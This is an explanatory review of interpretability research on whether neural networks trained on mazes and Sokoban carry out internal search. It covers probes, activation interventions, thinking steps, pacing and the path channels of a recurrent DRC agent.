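# Internal search in neural networks trained on mazes, Sokoban and search traces

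## What counts as search in a neural network, and how it is tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives good answers to example problems, but nobody specifies the method it should use. A trained network that solves a new maze may therefore have worked through possible routes and kept one that reached the exit, as a textbook search algorithm would. Or it may have learned a pattern, such as "at each junction, turn towards the exit", that happens to work on mazes like those in its training examples. Both methods give the same output on such mazes, so telling them apart takes evidence about the computation inside the network, or about its answers on problems where the two methods give different results.

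Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of problem. In a maze, the network must find a path from a start to a goal through a grid of open cells and walls. Path-finding in graphs is the same task without the grid. The network receives a list of points and the links between them, and must name a chain of links from one point to another. The third kind is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target square.

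Sokoban is by far the hardest of these. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. In a maze, the agent can undo a wrong turn by walking back. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 proof by Joseph Culberson that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

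However, the proof concerns boards of unlimited size, while these networks play on 64 squares with four boxes. Four identical boxes and one agent have at most about 38 million arrangements on such a board, which an ordinary program can enumerate. The proof therefore does not show that a network must search to play at this size. A more practical reason to use Sokoban is that it has many levels in which the obvious first push makes the level unsolvable.

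### Four classical algorithms on one small maze

The maze below has ten open cells. A is the start, G is the goal, each # is a wall, and moves go up, down, left or right.

```
#  A  #  #  #
X  B  C  D  #
Y  #  #  E  F
Z  #  #  #  G
```

The only route runs from A to G in alphabetical order and takes six moves. X, Y and Z form a dead end.

Breadth-first search explores all places one step from the start, then all places two steps away, and so on. A* search always explores the unexplored place with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. In a maze, a common estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross, ignoring walls. Bidirectional search extends paths forward from the start and backward from the goal until they meet. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks cells that have only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, which leaves the solution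 path open.

| Algorithm | Order in which it touches cells (semicolons separate rounds) | Cells it never touches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | A; B; C, X; D, Y; E, Z; F; G | none |
| A* search | A; B; C; D; E; F; G | X, Y, Z (X gets a score but no visit) |
| Bidirectional search | A and G; B and F; C, X and E; D, Y and, from the goal side, D again | Z |
| Dead-end filling | Z; Y; X | A to G |

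A* avoids the dead end at junction B by comparing the scores of cells C and X. C is two moves from the start and an estimated four from the goal, so it scores six. X is also two moves from the start but an estimated six from the goal, so it scores eight. Every cell on the true route scores six, so A* reaches the goal without exploring X. It would have explored a dead end that ran towards the goal.

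Dead-end filling blocks Z, which leaves Y with one open neighbour, then blocks Y, then X. B still has two open neighbours, A and C, so the process stops. The algorithm never builds or compares candidate routes, yet it solves every maze that has no loops. But removing the wall directly below C would open a new cell that joins C to E, and C, D, E and the new cell would form a ring. Every cell in a ring has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling would leave the whole ring in its answer, whereas breadth-first search would return one of the two equally short routes.

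*Search* is generating several possible partial or complete plans, evaluating them and choosing among them. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions, here "down, right, right, down, right, down", and a network can represent one without having searched for it. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training problems without doing the computation the task was meant to require. "Turn towards the goal" is a shortcut that happens to solve the small maze, because it picks C over X at B. Dead-end filling is a complete and correct algorithm for loop-free mazes, but these are an easy class of path-finding problems, so whether it is also a shortcut depends on whether the designers meant the task to require a general path-finding method.

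### Where a network can repeat a step

All four algorithms repeat a simple step many times, so a network that imitates one needs a way to repeat that step. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to a state it carries forward. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban. Its best-known version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each action. Each run is called a *tick*, so three ticks give nine successive layers of computation per action. The state has the shape of the board, and each layer updates a square mainly from the squares next to it. If a network of this design carried out dead-end filling on the small maze, the information that Z is a dead end would need three such updates to reach the junction at B.

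In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each piece of text (a token) has an internal representation, which a stack of layers updates by attending to the other tokens. Each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps a pass can contain. Each token the transformer generates is added to its input for another pass, so it can carry out a much longer computation by generating intermediate text than it can before generating its first token.

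### Three definitions

Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour and name three properties that an agent equipped with planning should show. It should generalise easily to new situations, because a planner computes each answer afresh, whereas a plain learned mapping struggles to cover a combinatorial space of positions. It should learn from relatively little data, on the intuition that the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also make good use of extra thinking time. They argue for ignoring the mechanism with a thought experiment in which a deep network learns from examples to reproduce the output of a real planning procedure almost perfectly. If planning required explicit look-ahead with a model of the environment, this network would not count as planning, even though its play would look the same.

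Other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, at least in the environments tested so far. Bush and colleagues raise this objection and require more than the behaviour itself. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually also require the agent to consult an explicit model of its world. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because the agent they study learned from rewards alone and has no such model. They accept predictions of consequences however the network makes them.

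Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a *causally represented plan* from search. Let z be the network's current internal state, s a future state of the puzzle, and a the action the agent will take in s. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model m can recover the action, so that a ≈ m(z, s) on average over future steps, and if editing z changes the agent's later actions in the way m predicts. Search requires the network to form several partial or complete plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value.

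A hypothetical network shows how much these verdicts can differ. Suppose a recurrent network has learned from a modest number of mazes to solve them by dead-end filling. On every tick, it switches off each cell, other than the start and the goal, that has just one neighbour still switched on. After the last tick, the agent walks along the remaining cells.

The network plans by the standard of Guez and colleagues, because it copes with new mazes, needed little data, and clears longer dead ends when given extra ticks. By the 2024 definitions of Taufeeque and colleagues, it has a causally represented plan, since the remaining cells fix the agent's moves and switching some of them off would reroute it. It does not search by those definitions, because no two routes ever compete. The answer is least settled under the conditions of Bush and colleagues. The network forms a plan and acts on it, but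 it fails their second condition, taken literally, because it only counts neighbours and never predicts what would follow from stepping onto X. However, the evidence Bush and colleagues accept for that condition is that a network avoids or improves bad plans as it computes. Viewed tick by tick, this network has two branches open at B and then one shrinks away, much as if the network had tried that branch and rejected it.

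Researchers use the word "search" for rather different findings. Bush and colleagues describe their Sokoban agent as doing something close to bidirectional search, mainly because its plans grow from both the boxes and the targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that a closely similar agent does not search, since they found no sign that it held several plans at once and no mechanism for comparing them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, much the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a mechanism by which the stronger of two competing paths suppresses the weaker. This meets much of what the earlier definition required.

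Search also may not require a network to hold several plans at once. Depth-first search, a standard textbook search method, follows one path until it fails and then backs up to try another. The 2024 definition allows for this because it does not require plans to be simultaneous, but an experiment that looks only for simultaneous plans could miss a network that tries them in turn.

### Five tests and what they leave open

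The oldest test is to give the network more computation and see whether it does better. Guez and colleagues replaced their agent's first actions with up to ten moves that had no effect, so that it kept computing while the board stayed the same. These extra time steps are called *thinking steps*, and with them the agent solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. Such a gain indicates that the network refines its answer through repeated steps, but it is weak evidence about what those steps are. The invented dead-end filler, for example, would also improve with more steps. The lack of a gain is also weak evidence against search, since the network may already have had all the time it needed.

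A more precise version of this test compares how much extra time the network needs with how much a known search algorithm would need. If the network were running something like A*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* has to explore more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such correlation in their 2024 study. This is evidence against A* with the heuristic they used to estimate how far each position is from a solution. They note that the agent could still be searching with a different heuristic.

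The second test examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It uses a *probe*, a simple, usually linear, model trained to predict a property from those activations. For each possible value k of the property, the probe has a list of weights w_k and computes the score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations at some place in the network. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. Bush and colleagues, for example, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a fifth possible value. "Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe that always predicted it would have high accuracy. They therefore measured performance on each of the five values separately and averaged the results.

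A probe can predict what an agent will do even if the agent has no plan. Sokoban has no element of chance, and neither does a trained agent that always takes its top-rated action. The agent's whole future therefore follows from the present board, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from the board alone. Keeping probes small makes this less likely. The smallest probes used by Bush and colleagues have 160 parameters and take as input only the 32 activations at one square. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. It did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation behind the predictions.

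Even a clean probe result shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the agent's future direction from its activations fairly well, but when they edited those activations to indicate another direction, the agent's move changed to match in only about 7% of cases. Their 2025 paper suggests that such edits have weak effects because probes put weight on any activation that correlates with the plan, including some that play no part in producing the behaviour.

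Hence the third test, *intervention*: editing a network's activations or weights to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. The simplest edit adds the probe's own weights to the activations, g + w_k, which pushes the reading towards k. Bush and colleagues did this on hand-made levels with a short route and a long one, to see whether they could make the agent take the long one. For harder levels Taufeeque and colleagues used a more exact edit. If h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights for the desired value and α a chosen target score, they replaced h by

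h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of p. This is the smallest change that lifts the score h · p to α, and it does nothing if the score is there already. They also set the scores of the rival directions to zero. The choice of α is delicate, since a low value has no effect and a high one makes the agent act at random.

Interventions need controls just as probes do, because an arbitrary edit may also make the network take the predicted path by chance. When Bush and colleagues substituted random vectors of about the same size, the agent still took the intended longer route in about three cases out of ten on one set of levels, compared with at least nine out of ten with the trained probes. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because editing the activations at one square leaves those for the rest of the board unchanged, and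 these may still encode the old plan and restore it.

The larger limitation is that a successful edit to a plan shows that the plan drives the behaviour, but not how the network produced the plan. A network that had recognised the maze and recalled a route would respond to the edit in the same way. To learn how a plan is produced, experimenters have to intervene on the mechanism that builds it. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in 2025 by deleting the connections through which two candidate paths inhibit each other, and both paths then stayed active. This is direct evidence about how the network selects among plans, but few networks in this field have been tested in a similar way.

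The fourth test uses *out-of-distribution* problems, which differ in kind or size from those in the training data. A real algorithm should still work on them, while a memorised pattern should fail, but the strength of the test depends heavily on how the problems differ. Many studies only make the mazes bigger. This is a weak way to tell algorithms apart, because any rule that works cell by cell, such as dead-end filling, also works on a bigger grid if it has time to run. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) also varied whether the maze contains loops and whether the start is a dead end, as A is in the small maze. Networks that coped well with bigger mazes did badly on both of these changes.

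Success on one kind of new problem is therefore weak evidence of success on another. Failure can also have more than one cause. A network that carried out dead-end filling perfectly would still fail on mazes with loops, because the algorithm itself fails on them. The fault may also lie outside the part of the network that computes the plan. The final stage of the Sokoban agent accepts only one board size, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace it before they could test the agent on larger levels.

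The last test compares the network's outputs with those of a named algorithm, including the wrong ones. In a maze with a single solution, all four of the algorithms above finish with the same path, and so does any network that solves it. Their outputs differ only when at least one of them is wrong, and dead-end filling makes a distinctive mistake, which is to leave loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues ran one recurrent maze network and dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of many sizes and with varying numbers of loops, and the outputs matched in 98.8% of them, including wrong answers. This is good evidence that the network behaves like dead-end filling, and the matches on mazes with loops are much stronger evidence than the rest. But the network also fails on some mazes whose start has several open neighbours, where dead-end filling succeeds.

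Knutson and colleagues say that the network "emulates" the algorithm when the match is of this looser kind. They distinguish this from a stronger match, in which the network's intermediate states follow the algorithm's steps one by one. On the small maze, the stronger match would require the dead-end cells to disappear from the network's internal state in the order Z, Y, X. A network running breadth-first search could produce the same final picture, but its activity would spread outwards from A.

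## A recurrent Sokoban agent that solves more levels when given time to think

Much of the evidence about learned planning in Sokoban comes from a recurrent agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, particularly the finding that it plays better when it is first made to wait a few steps. They called the design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC(D, N), where D is the number of layers and N is the number of ticks before each action. The best-known version is DRC(3,3).

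### How the network works

An encoder first turns the picture of the board at time t into an array i_t with the same layout as the board. Each layer then keeps two sets of numbers for every square, a memory c and an output h, with 32 numbers (channels) in each. On tick n, layer d updates them as follows:

c_d^n = F ⊙ c_d^{n−1} + I ⊙ U

h_d^n = O ⊙ tanh(c_d^n)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. F, I and O lie between 0 and 1. F sets how much of the old memory to keep, I how much of the new content U to write, and O how much of the memory to pass on. The layer computes F, I, O and U from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below, using 3-by-3 convolutions. These apply the same weights at every square and use only the values at that square and its eight neighbours. The bottom layer receives the top layer's output from the previous tick instead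 of output from a layer below.

If s stands for all the memories and outputs together, and f_θ for one pass through the D layers, the state from which the agent chooses its action at time t is

s_t = f_θ(… f_θ(f_θ(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t) …, i_t), with f_θ applied N times.

DRC(3,3) performs nine successive layer updates per action. A 3-by-3 convolution carries information one square, so nine updates can carry it about once across the board's playable area, which is eight squares wide. The network also sends the average and the maximum of each channel to every square, which spreads coarse information faster. Without this addition, the agent learned more slowly but ended up equally good.

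After the last tick, a small conventional network reads the top layer and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The state then carries over to the next time step, so six thinking steps add 54 layer updates before the agent has to choose a move.

The agent learns from reward alone. It earns 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and pays a small charge for every step. The charge was 0.01 for Guez and colleagues, but 0.1 for Taufeeque and colleagues, who later trained their own copy. If g_t is the reward that followed a move a_t (discounted, and partly estimated), v_t the reward the network had predicted, and π(a_t) the probability it gave to the move, training changes the weights in the direction

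(g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t).

Training makes a move more likely if it turned out better than predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. This rule does not require the network to predict the next board or write down a sequence of moves.

### Boxoban and the first results

Guez and colleagues generated and released a collection of levels now called Boxoban. Every level is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and walls around the edge. The *unfiltered* set has 900,000 training levels. For the *medium* set, they kept only levels that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory erased at every time step. The *hard* set has 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts.

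They compared the DRC with several other designs on unfiltered test levels:

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3) | board-shaped memory, repeated layers | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | many convolutional layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | fewer convolutional layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | learns a model of the game and runs it forward | 21% | 84% |
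| Flat LSTM(3,3) | memory without the board's layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | builds a small look-ahead tree inside the network | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | copies the structure of a route-finding algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The designs with planning built in did worse than plain convolutional networks. This is only weak evidence against building it in, because the networks were not matched in size. The value iteration network had about 63,000 weights, while DRC(3,3) has more than a million. Guez and colleagues listed about two million for DRC(3,3), but Taufeeque and colleagues counted 1.29 million in their copy and learned from the original team that some of the published counts were typos. The I2A result is also below the 90% originally reported for it under somewhat different training conditions.

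Two further tests measured how well the DRC generalises. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5%. These results make it unlikely that DRC(3,3) plays well because it memorised levels. They do not isolate the value of computation, because DRC(3,3) has more weights than DRC(1,1) as well as more computation per action.

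A DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation. Levin Tree Search, an explicit search program that explores sequences of moves one by one, solved 94% in ten hours, using a DRC(1,1) to suggest promising sequences.

### What a few thinking steps change

Guez and colleagues measured the 5% gain on medium levels using five trained networks that each played the same 5,000 levels. They saw no such gain in a flat LSTM. But that network played much worse and compressed the whole board into 200 numbers, so we can't tell from its failure to improve which missing feature mattered.

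The medium levels are ones that a network with one recurrent layer update per action, and no way to carry its work forward, had failed to solve. This filter probably selects for levels on which more computation helps, which would increase the measured gain. The agent already solves 99% of the unfiltered levels, which leaves hardly any room for improvement.

Taufeeque and colleagues reproduced the effect in their own DRC(3,3), which solved 76.6% of medium levels without extra time. Six thinking steps raised this by 4.7 percentage points, and the success rate dropped slightly with more than 16 steps. With six steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had failed before, and failed 2.2% that it had solved. It also finished 19% of levels with a better total reward and 5.3% with a worse one. Some of these changes may be noise, since any disturbance at the start of a level can send the agent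 down a different path, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce about three new successes for every new failure.

Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, its usual mistake without that time was putting the first box on a target about four steps too early. In one level with four boxes, the outcome depends on three of them, A, B and C. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right, then blocks B's route while trying to deliver A. With six thinking steps, it delivers A first, which leaves room for B and then C. In another level, thinking makes the agent slower, because it delivers one box first and has to walk back for another.

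Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the gain from thinking time throughout training, as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. On hard levels it grew a little more until 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. They speculate that the agent learns to take the time it needs on medium levels without being forced to.

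### Pacing

The agent seems to take extra time on its own. It sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, which lowers its reward and leaves the board unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They call this *pacing*, and argue that training encourages it because it gives the network time to improve its plan before making a push that it cannot undo. Under their reward scheme, six steps of pacing incur a penalty of 0.6 and delay the reward of 10 for finishing, so pacing can increase the total reward on levels where a hasty push would make the puzzle unsolvable.

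To test this, they used a probe that reads the agent's planned box movements from its activations (the next section describes it). They scored the probe's predictions with F1, which is high only if the predictions are correct and complete. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at comparable times outside cycles. It then rose 60% faster during cycles, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60 outside them.

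This comparison matched steps by how far into the level they occurred, but not by how good the plan already was. A poor plan has more room to improve, so part of the faster change may be due to that rather than to pacing.

Experiments that controlled when the agent could move give better evidence. Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues also interrupted the agent just before a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution. The cycles therefore helped mainly by giving the agent more time.

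An unsettled plan could produce much the same results. The agent may set off in one direction, switch plans and come back, and forced thinking would prevent this too by letting the plan settle first. In a hand-made level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps right before returning and going left.

A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could also choose a no-op, a move with no effect. Each ordinary move carried a penalty of 0.1, and each no-op a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. Agents with a smaller no-op penalty used no-ops more often, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant. An agent that was only dithering would have no particular reason to replace its loops with no-ops. The agents' success rates on medium levels ranged from about 70% down to 60%, which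 Taufeeque and colleagues treat as a small difference, but it makes the agents harder to compare.

The paper describes pacing as deliberate, but the network may have no internal signal for it. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. A learned tendency to move around harmlessly while the plan is still changing would explain the results equally well.

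### Does the gain come from search?

Extra thinking time would help a network that compares several plans, but it would also help many networks that do not. The DRC passes most of its information between neighbouring squares, so any method that builds a route this way needs more updates for longer routes. The network could also start with one rough plan and correct it piece by piece, without holding an alternative. Both possibilities fit the finding that longer solutions need more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues favour gradual refinement guided by heuristics, though they say their results are also compatible with search.

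Their comparison with A* was meant to be more specific. They report no correlation between thinking steps and the number of positions A* explored in the main text, but a weak one in the figure caption. Their A* program used a crude heuristic that added up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls and the other boxes.

The measure itself is also a problem, because A* explores one position at a time, whereas the DRC updates every square at once. If a search extended many routes in parallel, the time it took would depend much more on their length than on their number. The A* program also had to find a shortest solution, while the agent only needs some solution within the time limit. The missing correlation is therefore good evidence against step-by-step imitation of this particular A* program, but only weak evidence about whether the agent searches in parallel.

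Extra thinking time helps the agent only up to a point, which is harder to reconcile with a general search algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues built larger levels that are long but straightforward, in which the agent must push boxes through zig-zag lanes, and replaced the network's final stage so that it could play them. The agent solved these levels up to 15 by 15 and failed at 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it had. On most other collections of larger levels, two to four thinking steps gave some benefit and more gave no further benefit, although one level needed 128. The agent solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

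An ordinary search program does not lose a solution when given more time. Training probably included few long runs on an unchanged board, so this network's state may drift when it runs for much longer than it did in training. Such drift would not rule out search during the first few steps.

### Recurrence and depth

Guez and colleagues had already found that repeated ticks were not essential. A DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per action, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but overtook it on medium levels, solving 94% of them to DRC(3,3)'s 91.5%. But both networks carry their state from one action to the next, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the computation happens across actions.

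Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained ConvLSTM agents that run through their layers once per action, some of which kept their state between actions while others lost it. Computation per action was about the same within each of three compute budgets, so networks with fewer layers had wider layers or more parallel modules. The table gives the share of 1,000 unfiltered test levels that the best configuration at each depth solved after 50 million training steps, averaged over three runs.

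| Budget | State between actions | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | kept | 86.0% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 86.1% | 79.0% |
| Small | lost | 3.2% | 30.5% | 59.6% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| Medium | kept | 93.2% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| Medium | lost | 3.9% | 39.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| Large | kept | 96.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
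| Large | lost | 4.6% | 52.9% | 78.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Agents that kept their state between steps did best with two to four layers, while those that didn't did best with eight to sixteen. The state most likely helps by letting the network continue an unfinished computation, since the whole board is visible at every step and the agent doesn't need to remember where things are. Probes support this explanation. A four-layer agent had a more complete plan than a two-layer agent at the start of a level, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps and solved almost as many levels. The state may also help an agent stick to one of several equally good plans, which would be a benefit of memory rather than computation.

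Extra layers should not make planning harder, but the deepest recurrent agents did poorly. Anokhin and colleagues note that this may be because deep recurrent networks are harder to train with their method, which traces errors back through a limited number of steps. The gap between recurrent and non-recurrent agents also depends on training time. After 2 billion training steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, which has no memory, solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for their DRC(3,3).

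An experiment without any memory between actions removes the possibility that the benefit comes from sticking to a plan. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained a transformer that applies the same block of two layers up to 16 times before each Boxoban move, then starts afresh for the next one. The rule for stopping is fixed in advance and has no learned parameters. If p_ℓ is the network's set of move probabilities after loop ℓ, it stops as soon as

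D_KL(p_{ℓ−1} | p_ℓ) < 0.001,

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous loop. What the network learns is how quickly its choice settles.

This network solved roughly twice as many unfiltered levels as one with 16 separate copies of the block, which has the same maximum depth and 16 times as many weights. A network that applied the block only once learned almost nothing. So depth mattered, and repeating the same step worked better than learning 16 different ones, at least within 100 million training steps. The looped network also beat a DRC(3,3), but Rusch and colleagues had removed that agent's memory between actions, so this was not a comparison with the agent of Guez and colleagues.

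Fixed runs of four or eight loops did substantially worse than the adaptive network, while a fixed run of 16 did equally well. The stopping rule therefore saved time without improving play. In levels the agent went on to solve, it averaged about six loops with one push remaining and more than ten with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, the number of loops was not clearly related to the number of pushes left.

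Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to predict the pushes in an optimal solution from the network's state after different numbers of loops. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% on the next push, from 30% to 45% on the fourth push, and only from 27% to 30% on the sixteenth push. Most of the extra computation seems to go into the next few pushes, because working out complete solutions should have made the later pushes much easier to predict too.

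## How the Sokoban agent builds and revises its plan

Thinking steps raise the agent's success rate. To learn what changes inside the network while the agent waits, Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the activations of a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 250 million steps. They expected the network to represent any plan in separate pieces, one for each square of the board, because each push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

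### What one square reveals

Besides the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, again with "never" as a possible value. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended. The correct label also changes during play. Once the agent has pushed a box off a square, the push label refers to the next such push, if there is one.

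Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Probes that read a single square of the network's memory did almost as well as probes that read a 3-by-3 block. Among probes that read the raw board instead, the larger ones did much better. So the network stores what it computes from a square's surroundings at that square's place in memory.

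When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected paths linking each box to a particular target. The predictions often contain mistakes, but far fewer for the boxes' movements than for the agent's. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans routes for the boxes first and then plans the agent's route.

### Plans that grow from both ends

The arrows change from tick to tick, and Bush and colleagues followed them in levels designed to make the changes easy to see. In some levels, a path grew from a box towards a target, and in others it grew backward from a target until it reached a box. Several paths often grew during the same tick, which takes no extra computation in this network.

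The planned paths also changed. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. That push would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, but within a few ticks the arrows showed a longer route that avoided this. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one path switched to a free target. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The examples show that the network can correct these mistakes, but not how often it does. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their own agent never corrected this kind of mistake and kept trying to put two boxes on one target.

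Changing the board itself gave mixed results. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the arrows changed to lead around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in three of their five examples but stayed the same in the other two. A program that ran a new search at every step would have found the shorter route every time. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. The network even formed routes on boards with no agent, although these sometimes disappeared after many steps.

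One experiment measured this backward growth. In each level, the agent starts next to a box that it could push straight onto a target. Doing so makes the level unsolvable, because the target lies at the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The experiment used 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps at length 2, one at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. The probes showed a path growing back from the far end, and the agent's first move changed when the path reached the entrance.

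This is good evidence that information travels backward along a route and that the agent cannot use it until it arrives. The same result could occur without the network comparing plans, because passing on the information that a square must stay clear would also take longer in a longer corridor.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tried to steer the agent onto a longer route in two sets of hand-made levels, 200 with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route at every step. On the long route, they added only the first arrow and removed it once the agent had followed it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, both with these edits and with random vectors of similar size.

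| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave very uneven results, so the advantage for box routes in the first layer is not large. The other differences are hard to explain unless the agent relies on these activations. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network itself filled in the missing arrows on the unedited part of the long route, so the edit changed a plan that the network then completed.

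Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version of this test in 2024. They trained and tested their probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. Each probe read all three layers at once, or 192 numbers per square. The box probe scored an F1 of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%. The box probe detected more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Taufeeque and colleagues then made about 24,000 edits, each to a single square. Edits to the box direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall, which the agent seldom made even after the edit. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case score by trying all three alternative directions for a box and counting a success if any of them worked without trapping it. The success rate rose to 82.5%, partly because each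 case had three chances to succeed. Edits to the agent direction worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the best-case score.

Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's walking in over 90% of levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues almost never could. The difference makes sense because Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route, step after step, in simple levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square in a hard level. Editing one walking arrow also leaves the box plan in place, and the network probably derives the arrow from that plan.

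A network without memory can also represent a plan like this. A probe on Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%. The ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer, mostly in the first four layers, but not from one move to the next.

Small probes that predict the next action also replaced the agent's final stage, which let it play on larger boards. They took the place of about 800,000 weights and agreed with the original on 77.9% of moves in medium levels. With them, the agent solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that exceeded 10 squares in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fit the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of a training level. Most of the skill must therefore lie in the recurrent layers.

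### Path channels

Probes combine many activations, so they can hide how simple the underlying representation is. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for interpretable features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. Every feature they could interpret already existed in a single channel, one of the 32 numbers each layer outputs for every square.

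In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the same network. In 20 of them, a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, so one channel marks all the "push right" squares and another all the "push down" squares. Ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions, which makes 59 *path channels* in total. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight represent the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning. The researchers corrected for activations that sit up to two squares away from the position they describe, and for channels where a negative value means that the feature is present.

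Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. For example, the network may plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The long-term "down" channel stores the later push, while the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel switched off. After the first push, this suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

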